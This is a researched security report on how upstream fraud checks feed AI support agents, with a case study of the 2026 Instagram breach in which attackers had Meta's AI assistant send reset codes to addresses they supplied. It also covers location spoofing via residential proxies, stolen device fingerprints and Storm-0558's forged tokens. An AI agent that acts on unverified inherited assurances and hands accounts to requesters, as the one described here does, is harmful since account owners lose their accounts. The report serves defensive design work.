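# When Earlier Fraud Checks Are Fooled: What a Downstream AI Agent Should Assume

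## How fraud checks are layered and what the AI agent receives

Fraud detection at an online service means telling an account's owner apart from someone pretending to be the owner. Services usually run several checks in sequence, most of them invisible to the user, and let through the requests that pass. Those requests used to go to a web form or a human support worker. Increasingly, they go to an AI agent, a language model that reads requests in plain words and can call functions that change the account.

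The agent therefore relies on checks that it did not run and usually cannot inspect. In the Instagram breach of 2026, hackers matched the account owner's region and then asked Meta's support chatbot to change the account's email address, according to Tangermann's *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (2026). Fadilpašić's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026) reports that hackers took over more than 20,000 accounts this way.

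A *signal* is data, such as a location or a device identifier, that a service uses as evidence about whether a request is honest. An *upstream check* is a test that the service applies before the request reaches the agent. The *downstream agent* is the AI system that receives the request after those tests and can act on it.

### One request, from the network to the agent

Suppose someone writes, "I am locked out, change my email address." Honest people often send this request because they have lost a phone or left the job whose email address they signed up with. It is also one of the most useful requests a thief could make, because services send password resets and login codes to the address on file, so whoever controls that address can usually take over the account.

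The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, treat account recovery separately from ordinary login. Account recovery applies when people lose control of the means they normally use to prove who they are. For accounts at the middle of three assurance levels, the guidelines require either two recovery codes obtained by different methods, one code plus a login method the person still controls, or a repeat of the original identity check. This demanding standard gives some idea of how much proof a recovery request deserves.

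The message first reaches the service as a network connection with an IP address, the number to which the internet routes replies. The service looks up that address in a database. *minFraud API Responses*, published by MaxMind, a company that sells such lookups, documents a typical result. It includes a country, a city and a postcode, each with a confidence figure, plus flags for addresses that belong to anonymising networks. In the sample response, the confidence is 75 for the country, 25 for the city and 10 for the postcode.

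This check measures where the connection joins the public internet, which may not be where the person is. For example, *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* (2023) tested the login checks of Google, Amazon and Facebook from outside, because few services publish how theirs work. Its tests "from abroad" all used a VPN, a service that relays traffic so that it appears to come from somewhere else.

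Device recognition comes next. The service compares details of the visitor's browser with those recorded on earlier visits. *Is This Really You?* (2020) selected five features for its study of login checks: IP address, the browser's self-description, language, login time and display resolution. None of these is secret, and many people share the same values. MaxMind therefore attaches a confidence figure to its device identifier, showing how likely it is to refer to a single device rather than a group of similar ones. Microsoft turns off its detection of unfamiliar sign-in properties for new users for at least five days while its software learns their habits, and it can do so again after a long period of inactivity.

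The service then combines the signals into a *risk score*, a number that estimates how likely fraud is. *Pump Up Password Security!* (2022) describes the usual method. Software compares the current values with the account's login history, computes a score, and uses thresholds to classify it as low, medium or high. A low-risk login goes through without the user noticing anything. If the risk is medium or high, the service asks for more proof or refuses the login.

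Vendors build risk scores in similar ways but report them on different scales. MaxMind's score is a percentage from 0.01 to 99, so 20 means a 20% chance of fraud. MaxMind never returns 0 because it considers any transaction potentially fraudulent. Google's reCAPTCHA, which mainly looks for bots, gives safer interactions higher scores. Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites* defines 1.0 as the safest score and 0.0 as the riskiest. Microsoft labels a sign-in "low" risk when it detects anomalies but is less confident that the account was compromised, and it has a separate category for no detected risk. So depending on the vendor, "risk: low" could describe a sign-in from the user's usual laptop and city, or one with detected anomalies.

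The last automatic check is session state. A *session* is the period after login during which a service treats a browser or app as the account holder. At login, the service issues a secret, commonly a cookie, which the browser sends with each later request. Under NIST's rules, a session can never count for more than the login that opened it. Our locked-out customer probably has no session, so the best evidence in the pipeline is missing from the request where it would help most. *Secure Service Agents with Customer Verification* (Ozil, 2025) describes support agents that Salesforce's customers deploy on portals open to guests, with no login.

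Finally, the message reaches the support agent. In Ozil's worked example, a fictional resort, the agent asks for an email address or username, and an automated flow emails a code to the customer. A second flow checks the code and sets a variable called Verified. Filters make the booking functions unavailable until that variable is true. This is a sensible design that adds a check right next to the agent. But the code tests whether someone controls the customer's mailbox, so some customers who want to change their email address will need another way to verify themselves because they have lost access to the old one.

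*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google handled that problem as of 2018. For accounts without two-factor login, Google's recovery process sometimes accepted weaker proof, such as the date the owner created the account or access to any email address. To compensate, it required several proofs in a row and blocked attempts from devices or networks that it rated high-risk. The process therefore relied more on invisible upstream checks when the person could offer only weaker proof.

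### Why the cheap checks come first

Every request carries an IP address and a browser description, so a service can read them with little effort and without asking the customer to do anything. Asking customers to prove their identity is more disruptive. Doerfler and colleagues challenged 300,000 randomly chosen logins from familiar devices or networks. Only 35% of users completed a prompt on their phone, 45% a code by text message, and 22% a code sent to a backup email address. These figures are probably lower than in normal use because the experiment let people skip the challenge after five seconds, and over 97% of users facing challenges got into their accounts within a short period. Challenging everyone would still annoy many honest customers and drive some away, so a service uses the IP address and browser description to decide whom to challenge.

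The same logic applies after login. A service can let someone browse on weak evidence of identity, then ask for stronger proof when they request a risky action, such as changing the account's email address. This is called *step-up verification*.

Any such filter makes two kinds of error. A *missed attack*, or false negative, is a fraudulent request that the check passes. A *false alarm*, or false positive, is an honest request that it flags. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. *Pump Up Password Security!* explains that if the threshold is too low, users must give fresh proof at every login. If it is too high, they are never asked for proof and every attack is classified as legitimate. Google leaned towards false alarms in the period that Doerfler and colleagues studied, which is reasonable when a false alarm only means that an honest user has to enter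 one code.

Layered checks stop most attacks. In the same study, Google's system blocked over 99.99% of automated hijacking attempts and 92% of those that began with phishing, where a fake page or message tricks the owner into giving up a password. The data are from 2018 and attackers have changed since, so the percentages are out of date, but there is no reason to think the basic approach is useless. However, the attacks that get through can look like normal use to systems further down. A phisher who had once got into an account faced no challenge on later visits, because Google's risk analysis did not trigger on repeated, successful access.

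The downstream agent receives an unrepresentative sample of requests because upstream checks have already stopped or challenged those that looked suspicious, including false alarms. Most of the requests that reach it come from honest customers, but some are attacks that the checks missed, and these carry the same passing result as the rest.

Some results also arrive too late. Microsoft detects anonymous IP addresses and unfamiliar sign-in properties in real time, but it calculates "impossible travel" (two sign-ins too far apart for the time between them) and sign-ins from a new country offline, after the event. Offline detections can take up to 48 hours to appear in Microsoft's reports. A support agent that answers in seconds will often have changed the email address before those checks produce a result.

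### Defence in depth

This arrangement is generally called *defence in depth*, which means using several protective layers so that one failure does not cause the loss. The phrase was originally military. *Defense in Depth*, a short history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how French and German armies in the First World War devised deep systems of connected trenches so that breaking the front line would not let an enemy through. The engineers who built plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, during the Second World War borrowed the image, speaking of "lines of defense": trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling, and a backup to the backup shutdown system.

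A 1957 US government report on reactor accidents, quoted by the NRC (2016), described layered defence by saying that even if the core were destroyed, the public would be in danger only if two more lines of defence also failed. The phrase "defense in depth" seems to have entered nuclear work in 1958, at Hanford, and a 1965 letter to Congress applied it to civilian reactors. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) concede in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* that the nuclear regulator has not always defined the term consistently. By 2018 the term was also in use for passwords, and the slides of Swiss Cyber Storm's talk *The Anatomy of Account Takeover* (2018) called for a "risk-aware, defense-in-depth system" at sign-in.

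The NRC's glossary entry *Defense-in-depth* specifies layers that are both redundant and *independent*, so that nobody relies exclusively on any one of them. Independence is hard to achieve for fraud checks. A reactor's layers have to withstand human and mechanical failures, but a login page, like the trenches, faces an enemy looking for a way through every layer. The location check, the device check and the risk score in the example also share inputs, which makes them considerably more likely to fail together than independent checks would be.

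### Three forms of inherited assurance

By the time the agent reads "I am locked out, change my email address", the service has already assessed the sender in some way. An *inherited assurance* is a belief about a request that the agent holds only because an earlier check is supposed to have established it. Inherited assurances can reach the agent in three forms.

The most visible signal the AI agent receives is an explicit field in the request, such as "risk: low". Google Cloud's *Pass data parameters* documents one for customer-service systems, "reserved_verified_customer", which a business can set to true and pass to a virtual agent during a conversation. Google Cloud's *Send reserved data properties* defines this as meaning that the business considers the person a legitimate customer, based on its own systems and processes. The field doesn't record which check the person passed or how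 long ago. Google Cloud's *User profile flags for calls* explains that human support staff can also switch a caller from unverified to verified with a click. "Verified" can therefore mean that the person passed a strong login check or only that a support worker believed them on the phone.

Google Cloud accepts this data signed or unsigned, through an interface that requires a key in both cases. A digital signature lets the recipient confirm who issued the data and that nobody has altered it since. Google's signed example also includes an expiry time, a little over two hours after issue, while the unsigned example has none. Signing defends well against *forging*, which means producing a false record that a check was passed, but it does nothing against *spoofing*, which means supplying false input so that a check working as designed gives the wrong answer. For example, if a thief's connection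 appears to come from the customer's home city and the location check passes, the service will sign the wrong result and the signature will be valid.

An assurance can also come as a standing instruction. The operator, meaning the business that deploys the agent, writes into the agent's configuration that users who reach this chat are already verified. Businesses seldom publish such instructions, but Google Cloud's "fixed" parameters are similar: an administrator enters a value once, and the system passes that same value to the agent automatically. Unlike a field, a standing instruction can't differ between an honest customer and a thief, because the operator wrote it before either arrived. It describes how the operator believes the pipeline works, and it will be out of date as soon as someone opens the chat to guests without updating the text.

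Sometimes the agent receives no risk field and no instruction about verification. The request has arrived and the function for changing email addresses is available, so the arrival itself looks like clearance. This happens often enough that Gearset, whose software reviews Salesforce configurations, has a rule that flags support agents with no customer verification step. Unlike the other two forms, silence is ambiguous. Every check may have passed, none may have run, or the results may have stayed in another system. MaxMind, for example, omits a field from its response when it has no relevant information for it.

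Designers can choose what a system does when a check is missing or gives no answer. It can *fail open*, which means allowing the action, or *fail closed*, which means refusing it. In Salesforce's training material, developers create a variable called IsVerifiedCustomer that starts out false, and Google's caller flag starts at "unverified", so in both cases a check that never ran leaves the customer unverified. An agent that assumes a request has been cleared just because it arrived fails open, quite possibly without anyone having decided that it should.

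In all three forms, the agent could take the inherited assurance at face value, ignore it, or *discount* it, which means giving it less weight than it would deserve if attackers could not fake it. The right amount of discounting depends on what the agent may conclude about a request from the fact that it arrived, which the pipeline does not specify.

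## The Instagram account recovery breach of 2026

In the spring of 2026, an AI-assisted recovery tool at Instagram let people reset the passwords of accounts they did not own. The main evidence about how this happened comes from letters that Instagram's owner, Meta, sent to state attorneys general, and from a video that the hackers published and journalists examined. The two sources broadly agree about what failed, but they differ on details that matter for this report, including whether a fooled location check contributed.

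### What the tool was for

Meta had good reasons to make account recovery easier. Before the breach, 41 state attorneys general had pressed the company about a sharp rise in account takeovers. *A Bipartisan Coalition of 41 Attorneys General Call on Meta*, from their national association (NAAG), describes users who turned to state officials because they struggled to get help from Meta. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) conceded that support had not always met expectations and announced simpler verification, an optional selfie video, and better recognition of people's usual devices and "familiar locations".

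According to the same announcement, the relative success rate of recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% in the US and Canada that year. A company can raise that rate by getting better at recognising owners or by requiring less proof from everyone, and the figure alone doesn't show which happened.

In March 2026, Meta launched an AI support assistant that could answer questions and act on requests, including password resets (Meta, 2026). It typically responded in under five seconds. Help for people who could not log in began with "select cases in the US and Canada". In its letters, Meta calls the breached system "High Touch Support", while journalists identified it as this assistant. The two are probably the same service or parts of one, since both helped locked-out users reset passwords, but Meta does not connect the names in its letters.

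### What the attackers asked for, and the missing check

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, gives the company's explanation. A locked-out user could ask the tool to send a password reset link to their email address. The system should have rejected any address that did not match the one on the account. Because of a bug in what Meta calls "a separate code path", it did not check this properly and sent reset links to addresses unconnected to the accounts.

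Krebs on Security (2026) describes the hackers' video, which shows a slightly different request. The attacker asks the assistant to link a new email address to the account, and the assistant sends that address a one-time code, which allows a password reset. The video is probably genuine, because TechCrunch confirmed that the mailbox visible in it had received the code, according to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot*.

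Meta describes a reset link sent to an unchecked address, while the video shows a new address and a code. Both may describe the same process, since The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reports that the attacker received a code and then a link. In both versions, the system treated an address supplied by the requester as if it belonged to the owner.

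The code made the process look more careful than it was, because a code sent to an address the requester has just typed in shows only that they can read email at that address. A code tests control of the owner's mailbox only if it is sent to the address on file.

Each part of the system seems to have relied on something that was false:

| Part of the system | What it treated as true | What was the case | Evidence |
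|---|---|---|---|
| Location check, if one ran | A connection from the owner's area probably comes from the owner | A VPN can supply that location | Hackers' video, press reports |
| Recovery tool | The address belongs to the owner, or other code will reject it | Nothing rejected it | Inference from Meta's letter |
| One-time code | Whoever receives the code is the owner | The code went to the attacker's mailbox | Krebs on Security, The Next Web |
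| Password reset | Whoever holds the link may choose a new password | The link had gone to a stranger | Meta's letter |

Meta insists in its letter that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". If so, Meta intended the tool to accept an address from the user and rely on other code to reject bad ones. This is a silent form of inherited assurance, in which the tool used the reset function because it was available. Meta does not specify whether the comparison should have run before the language model saw the request or after the model called the reset function. Its promise to fix the check in the "recovery entry point" suggests that the check belonged near the start.

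### Dates and number of accounts

According to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), Meta reported that the breach occurred on 17 April and that the company discovered it on 31 May, 44 days later. Meta reported that 20,225 people were affected, including 30 in Maine.

Press reports suggest a messier timeline. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) relays a report that Telegram users had been discussing the vulnerability since March. This doesn't necessarily contradict Meta's account, because people may discuss a weakness for weeks before anyone exploits it. The end date is harder to reconcile with that account, because Ars Technica's *Hackers duped Meta AI support chatbot to steal celebrity Instagram accounts* (2026) dates an emergency patch to 29 May, two days before Meta says it discovered the problem.

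Reports also disagree about whether 20,225 is a minimum or a maximum. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, says that Meta notified "at least" that many people that hackers had compromised their accounts. The Nebraska letter counts 37 people in that state whose passwords were reset through the tool, who did not use two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorised party had "likely accessed". But Meta calls the 37 an upper bound because some of those logins may have come from the real owners. SecurityWeek reports that Meta said the national total could be smaller for the same reason.

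The national figure is therefore best read as the maximum number of accounts hackers entered through this flaw, if Meta found every suspicious reset. It excludes people whose passwords the hackers reset but whose accounts they couldn't enter, so it doesn't measure how often the tool sent a link to the wrong person.

It is also uncertain whether some of the famous accounts were taken in this breach. Early reports listed those of the Obama White House, the cosmetics retailer Sephora and John Bentivegna, the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that Meta confirmed the White House hack but disputed that the attackers used this method. Many of the other targets had short usernames, which collectors buy. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million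 dollars in total.

### What Meta disabled and what it promised

Meta says it disabled the tool on the day it identified the exploitation, which took the faulty code path out of use. It also cancelled every outstanding reset link that the path had produced. It placed potentially affected accounts behind a security checkpoint, so nobody could get in without authenticating again, and told the owners to set new passwords.

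Before relaunching the tool, Meta promised to make the system check email addresses against existing account information before starting any password reset. It also said it was reviewing similar recovery processes across its platforms.

It is unclear how quickly the fix took effect. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said on 1 June that the company had resolved the issue. The next day more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* repeats an unverified claim from one such channel that Meta had removed only the button leading to the tool and left the underlying service reachable. Some of the later alarm may have come from Meta's own work to secure accounts, which Stone warned might trigger password reset notifications.

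As of early December 2026, Meta does not appear to have announced the tool's return, and no regulator appears to have announced action against the company over the breach. The product page for Meta's AI support assistant still offers help to logged-out users in some US and Canadian cases, but it is undated and does not mention a relaunch. In August, Meta (2026) was gradually rolling out a different AI assistant to developers who use its platform, and expected it to reach all of them by mid-September. That assistant answers questions about matters such as app permissions and business verification.

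### Whether location mattered

Most press accounts, including Tangermann's, say location played a part in the attack. Krebs on Security describes the attacker in the video as appearing to use a VPN address in or near the target's usual hometown. The news report quoted in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026) says this was done to avoid triggering Instagram's automated protections. Engadget went further and inferred that the chatbot relied on the account holder's location to enable support, citing Meta's earlier remark about "familiar locations".

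Meta does not mention location in its letter. It does use location elsewhere, and in its March announcement it described an AI system that stopped a takeover by connecting a login from a new location with a password change and profile edits. But this doesn't show that a location check ran on the recovery requests, or that the attackers would have failed without the VPN.

The VPN could also have helped attackers reach the tool, because Meta had opened login help only to some users in the US and Canada. An attacker elsewhere may have needed an address in one of those countries. Or the VPN may have done nothing, since people who share a working method tend to copy every step, including unnecessary ones. Settling this would require comparing attempts from matching and non-matching locations, and neither Meta nor the journalists appear to have published such a comparison.

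Even if the hackers fooled a location check, the missing email comparison was the more basic fault. Someone living next door to the account's owner would have passed the location check without faking anything, and the system would still have sent the reset link to the neighbour's email address. A working email comparison would have blocked this path even for an attacker whose location matched perfectly. The breach is therefore much stronger evidence of the harm a missing check can do than of the harm spoofed location can do.

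Reports that attackers fooled a selfie check deserve even more caution. SecurityWeek's *Meta AI Hands Over High-Profile Instagram Accounts to Hackers* says attackers reportedly altered victims' photos with AI tools when the chatbot asked for a selfie. The Decoder attributes a similar claim about AI-generated video to one blog, The CyberSec Guru. Meta's letter doesn't mention selfies either.

### Two-factor authentication protected accounts

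Two-factor authentication requires a password and a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from the owner's phone. Early reports disagreed about whether it stopped the attack. In its first article, SecurityWeek said that the attack "inexplicably" bypassed it. Android Authority reported that Jane Manchun Wong, a researcher known for finding unreleased features in apps, claimed someone had taken over one of her secondary accounts even though it had this protection.

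Treating the password reset and the login as separate events resolves most of the conflict. Engadget corrected its article on 10 June to say that hackers had triggered password resets on protected accounts but had not taken those accounts over. An owner could therefore find that a stranger had changed the password and reasonably conclude that the protection had failed, even though the stranger still could not log in.

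Meta's letter also says that the attacker could log in after a reset only if the owner had not enabled two-factor authentication. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers said their method failed against every account that had it. Krebs on Security judged that even codes sent by text message would probably have been enough to stop it. The hackers' admission is useful evidence because people advertising a hacking method have little reason to understate what it can do. The figure of 20,225 is not further evidence of this, since Meta counted only accounts without two-factor authentication.

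Wong's report remains unexplained. The attackers might have used another method on that account, or there may have been an exception that Meta did not describe. One unverified case doesn't outweigh the agreement between Meta and the attackers.

Two-factor authentication worked because it did not depend on the recovery tool's result. The tool had in effect treated the attacker as the owner, but logging in still required a second factor that the attacker did not have.

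### A missing check or an over-trusting agent

Meta's letter describes an ordinary software bug, in which a comparison that should have run did not. Others blame the decision to let a language model handle account recovery at all. Schneier, a security technologist, wrote that Meta had probably blocked this tactic, but that many others exist and nobody can block them as a class. In this view, chatbots are "not trustworthy enough for this application".

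FDD's *Pro-Iran Hackers Outsmart Meta AI Chatbot, Access High-Profile Accounts* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, supports the second diagnosis. It says attackers kept asking the chatbot until it complied, which makes the breach sound like persuasion. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher interviewed by Krebs on Security, likewise compared the chatbot to a support worker whom a caller talks into breaking the rules.

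If the attackers had to persuade the model, some wordings should have worked much better than others. If the system never compared the addresses, a plain request would have been enough, and an honest user who mistyped their address could have sent a reset link to a stranger. Most of the reporting fits the second explanation. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, one of the earliest reports, describes a short, polite request with no trick in it. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the attack hardly counted as prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text so that a model follows them. The repeated requests in FDD's account are harder to explain this way, but language models vary in their answers, so a second attempt can succeed without being more persuasive.

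The missing comparison is the better-supported explanation of why the links went to the wrong people. Meta does have an interest in finding that "the tool worked properly", because it is putting AI into more of its products, and one of its lawyers wrote the letter. But Meta could inspect the code, it was writing to officials who could investigate, and the remedy it promised matches the fault it described.

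That doesn't excuse the system's design. Willison complained that Meta had connected a support bot to a function that could take over an account in one step. SecurityWeek called the flaw a "confused deputy", an old term for a program that is induced to use its authority on behalf of someone who has less. The assistant could start a password reset on any account, including one the requester had no right to reset. For accounts without two-factor authentication, the email comparison was apparently the main safeguard against such resets. Bugs in a comparison like this are ordinary, and one bug should not be enough to give away an account.

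The Next Web argues that a human support agent would have verified the caller's identity first. That may be true, but Goldin's comparison weakens the argument, because callers also talk human staff into handing over accounts. A person using the same faulty recovery system could have sent the same link. The stronger criticism is that Meta gave a fast, always-available tool this much authority with so few safeguards.

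### What a more suspicious agent could have seen

Distrusting the requester would not have been enough to stop the attack. An agent that gave no weight to a matching location, or to the fact that the request had reached it, could still have sent the link if it believed that the reset function would refuse a wrong address. The agent also had to doubt that function, or check the address before calling it.

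Whether the agent could have checked the address depends on what information it had, which Meta has not disclosed. The check would have been easy if the agent could read the address on file or call a function that returned only "match" or "no match". Such a function would also keep the owner's address hidden from the model. Without either, the agent could not have detected a mismatch, however suspicious it was. It could only have asked for other proof, refused, or passed the request to someone with more information.

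However, the mismatch may have been visible in the request itself. In Meta's version, the user asks for a link to be sent to "their" address, and the agent can tell that the address is wrong only by checking the account's records. In the hackers' video, the attacker asks to link a *new* address. The word "new" suggests that the address is not on the account, so the agent had a reason to ask for proof of ownership without checking the records.

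The agent almost certainly could not see the pattern from one conversation. If all 20,225 cases were attacks, they averaged about 460 a day over the 44 days, and each would have looked like one locked-out customer with an email address. A system that monitored resets across all accounts could have detected that many links were going to addresses never before connected to the accounts.

Even if the agent had spotted the mismatch, it would have faced a hard decision, because an owner who has lost access to their old mailbox would cause the same mismatch. The comparison that Meta promised would block the reset for both the owner and the thief. To let the owner back in, the service needs stronger proof, such as NIST requires for account recovery. A familiar location or a code sent to the new address doesn't provide that proof.

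## What a passed check proves, and five ways it can mislead

A passed check shows only that at time T, check C received input I and returned yes to question Q, which is narrower than showing that the person is genuine. For our locked-out customer, one such check is a location lookup. I is the IP address of the connection, T is the moment the customer opened the chat, and Q is roughly "Has this account logged in from this area before?"

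The agent needs to know whether the person writing owns the account and may replace its email address now. An inherited assurance is the agent's belief that this person may make this change, based only on a report that C returned yes to Q about I at T.

That belief is justified only if five conditions hold. C must have run, and the report must have come from C. The input must reflect the person's real circumstances, not values an attacker chose. Whatever was true at T must still be true. And a yes to Q must be a good reason to allow this particular action. Each of these conditions can fail without the agent seeing any sign of it.

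Even when all five conditions hold, a check can miss an attack because of where the service set its threshold. The service can measure these misses on past logins and decide how many to tolerate. The failures below are harder to measure. In most of them, the check worked as designed or never ran.

### An input the attacker chose

Location and device checks sensibly compare a login with the account owner's earlier sessions. *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking, gives the example of a thief who tries a stolen password on their own computer, which will not match those sessions.

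The arithmetic of a risk score shows what this idea takes for granted. *Pump Up Password Security!* uses a model that Google, Amazon and LinkedIn apparently also used in some form. It computes

$$\text{risk} = \left(\prod_{k} \frac{p(x_k)}{p(x_k \mid \text{user})}\right) \times \frac{p(\text{user} \mid \text{attack})}{p(\text{user} \mid \text{legitimate})}$$

$x_k$ is the value of one signal, such as the country or the browser. The top of each fraction is how common that value is across all logins, and the bottom is how common it is in this user's own history. The last factor compares how often attackers target this user with how often the user logs in. Suppose 1% of all logins come from a certain city, but 80% of this user's do. A login from that city multiplies the risk by 0.01/0.8, or 0.0125, an 80-fold reduction.

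The weak point is the fraction's numerator. It should measure how common the value is among attackers, but the basic model uses the value's frequency among all logins. That is reasonable if attackers log in from anywhere, with any browser. But a thief who has picked the customer's city gets the same 80-fold reduction as the customer.

An extended version of the model, which estimates attackers' habits from failed logins, performed worse. The attackers in the data had probably chosen popular browsers, so the model gave high risk scores to honest people who used those browsers and made attackers with unusual browsers harder to detect.

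#### Home addresses for rent

Attackers can now disguise their location by renting a *residential proxy*, which relays their traffic through a device in somebody's home so that it reaches websites from that household's IP address. According to the FBI's *Evading Residential Proxy Networks*, a warning from March 2026, customers of these services can choose which city the address is in. In the FBI's example, a criminal with a victim's leaked bank login connects from an address in the victim's city, which makes the bank less likely to flag the activity. Many of the devices are TV boxes, routers or digital picture frames whose owners don't know that their devices are relaying a stranger's traffic.

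The location database is correct here, because the address does belong to a house in that city. The error is assuming that the person using the address is there too. A lookup that flags known anonymising networks helps less here than with an ordinary VPN, because the address comes from a normal internet provider and the household also uses it for honest traffic.

These networks are large. 911 S5, which ran from 2014 to 2022, included more than 19 million compromised addresses in over 190 countries, according to the FBI's *Guidance on the 911 S5 Residential Proxy Service*. In January 2026, Google took down domains belonging to another network, IPIDEA, as Reuters reported in *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026). Google said it had seen more than 550 threat groups use IPIDEA addresses in a single week, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by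 550+ threat groups* (2026).

In July, Google and the FBI acted against another network, NetNut. Krebs on Security (2026) identifies its operator as Alarum Technologies, a publicly traded Israeli company, and reports that the FBI seized hundreds of domains. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) estimates that NetNut had at least 2 million devices and counts 316 groups using it in one week in June.

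Google believes it cut NetNut's pool of devices by millions but doesn't expect that to end the problem. After the IPIDEA takedown, it saw operators who had lost devices buy capacity from competitors and resell it. So a service can't assume that a successful takedown has made its location signal trustworthy again.

The weekly counts measure how many groups used the networks, not how much fraud they committed. The groups include spies and people breaking into corporate systems, and the counts don't show what share of account takeovers comes through home IP addresses. They do show that an attacker can buy an IP address in a matching city. The networks also cause false alarms. Google warns that other services may flag or block legitimate traffic from people whose devices have been hijacked.

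#### Stolen devices on the shelf

Criminals have been able to buy device signals as well as passwords. Genesis Market, which police closed in April 2023, sold logins stolen from infected computers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Marketplace Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that it had offered more than 80 million credentials from over 1.5 million computers since 2018. The market also sold device "fingerprints", the combinations of device identifiers and browser cookies that websites use to recognise returning customers. A buyer could therefore appear to be the account owner using their usual computer.

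Campobasso and Allodi studied a Russian market of the same type in *Impersonation-as-a-Service* (2020). It offered profiles of more than 260,000 internet users, and buyers could search them by location and by the services for which the market held stolen data. They point out that risk-based login checks depend on attackers being unable to systematically recreate a victim's profile unless they already control the victim's computer. The market removed that limit because whoever infected the computer could sell the profile to people without the skills to infect it themselves.

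Campobasso and Allodi also cite research by Thomas and colleagues in which attacks using profile data from phishing were 40 times more likely to succeed than attacks using leaked passwords. That figure probably overstates what the profiles contribute, because a phishing victim has just typed in a working password, while many leaked passwords are old or belong to a different site.

#### How well the signals separate owners from attackers

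*Pump Up Password Security!* measured location and browser signals at Telenor, a Norwegian telecoms company, using 31.3 million login attempts on the accounts of 3.3 million users. Of the attacks it identified, 97% came from outside the victim's country, so a crude country check would stop most of those attacks. But the study identified attacks by comparing IP addresses with a public list of attack sources, so an attacker on an unlisted home connection would not appear in the count.

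The study then assumed that attackers had the right password and let them match more and more of the victim's usual signals. For the hardest case, it replayed 87 real takeovers that Telenor's security team had found. The results below are for users with 12 earlier logins on record.

| What the attacker matched | Share of attacks caught | Median logins between requests for fresh proof from the owner |
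|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 99% | 6 |
| The victim's country, with a popular browser | 99% | 4 |
| The victim's country, with a likely browser and device | 99% | 4 |
| Whatever the real attackers matched | 78% | 6 |
| Whatever the real attackers matched | 83% | 1.7 |
| Whatever the real attackers matched | 90% | 1 |

The signals worked well against attackers who copied only the obvious details. But a setting that asked owners for fresh proof at every sixth login would have missed 19 of the 87 real takeovers. Catching 90% of them would have required asking for proof at every login, which would have made the signals pointless.

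The count of 87 is small and excludes takeovers that nobody noticed. The simulated attackers in the victim's country may also have been easier to catch than an attacker using a residential proxy, because their addresses were already on the attack list. Within the address signal, the model gave a weight of 0.6 to the exact address, 0.3 to the network operator and 0.1 to the country. A connection rented from the account owner's internet provider would match both the operator and the country. The exact address would still differ, but it also differs for an honest customer whose provider has assigned a new one.

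Results also depend heavily on settings. The study tested a simpler model that looks only for exact matches in the user's history. After a tiny change to its threshold, the model caught 53% of attackers in the victim's country, down from 96%. Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono reached a similar conclusion in *What's in Score for Website Users* (2021) after following 780 users of a smaller service for 1.8 years. The agent can't see these settings, and "Risk: low" looks the same whichever threshold produced it.

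Some location signals are harder to fake than others. For example, a server can send a small packet to the visitor's device and time the reply. An attacker can use a relay in the right city to get a local IP address, but the reply still has to travel from the attacker's device. At Telenor, these times differed enough to narrow a phone's location down to a group of countries and, to some extent, to regions within Norway.

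The measurements were noisy, with a typical standard deviation of 290 milliseconds within a country. Phones in Malaysia appeared very close because the company ran mobile networks there. The method makes the attacker's job harder, since passing it takes a device that is physically in the right area. An attacker who controls such a device, such as a computer infected with malware, can still pass.

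A component that relies on "location: familiar" or "device: recognised" assumes that the person could not influence what the check measured. People can always influence their IP address or browser description to some extent, and how useful the signal remains depends on how many attackers do so.

### A forged record

An attacker who spoofs a location still has to go through the location check, but one who can write the check's result can skip it. In May 2023, a hacking group known as Storm-0558 began reading email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments, without logging in as anyone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, reports that the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Investigators believe the group was spying for China.

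When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a *token*, a digitally signed record of who the user is. The mail system verifies the signature and opens the mailbox. Storm-0558 had obtained one of the keys Microsoft uses to sign these tokens, so it could forge its own.

The stolen key should have been useless for two reasons. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and planned to retire it by March 2021. It was also a key for consumer accounts, so it should never have given access to an organisation's mailbox.

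Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how the consumer key came to work. In 2018 the company began publishing its consumer and enterprise keys in a shared list to help applications that serve both. It updated its documentation to tell developers to check which kind of key had signed a token, but it did not add that check to the software library it supplied for verifying signatures. When the mail team switched to the shared list in 2022, its developers "incorrectly assumed libraries performed complete validation".

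The mail system had therefore verified only that some key on Microsoft's list had signed the token, but it accepted this as proof that the enterprise identity system had issued the token for that mailbox. The Review Board puts more of the blame on the library, which Microsoft had "not adequately updated". The two accounts are compatible, because the documentation left the check to the application's developers, who thought the library did it.

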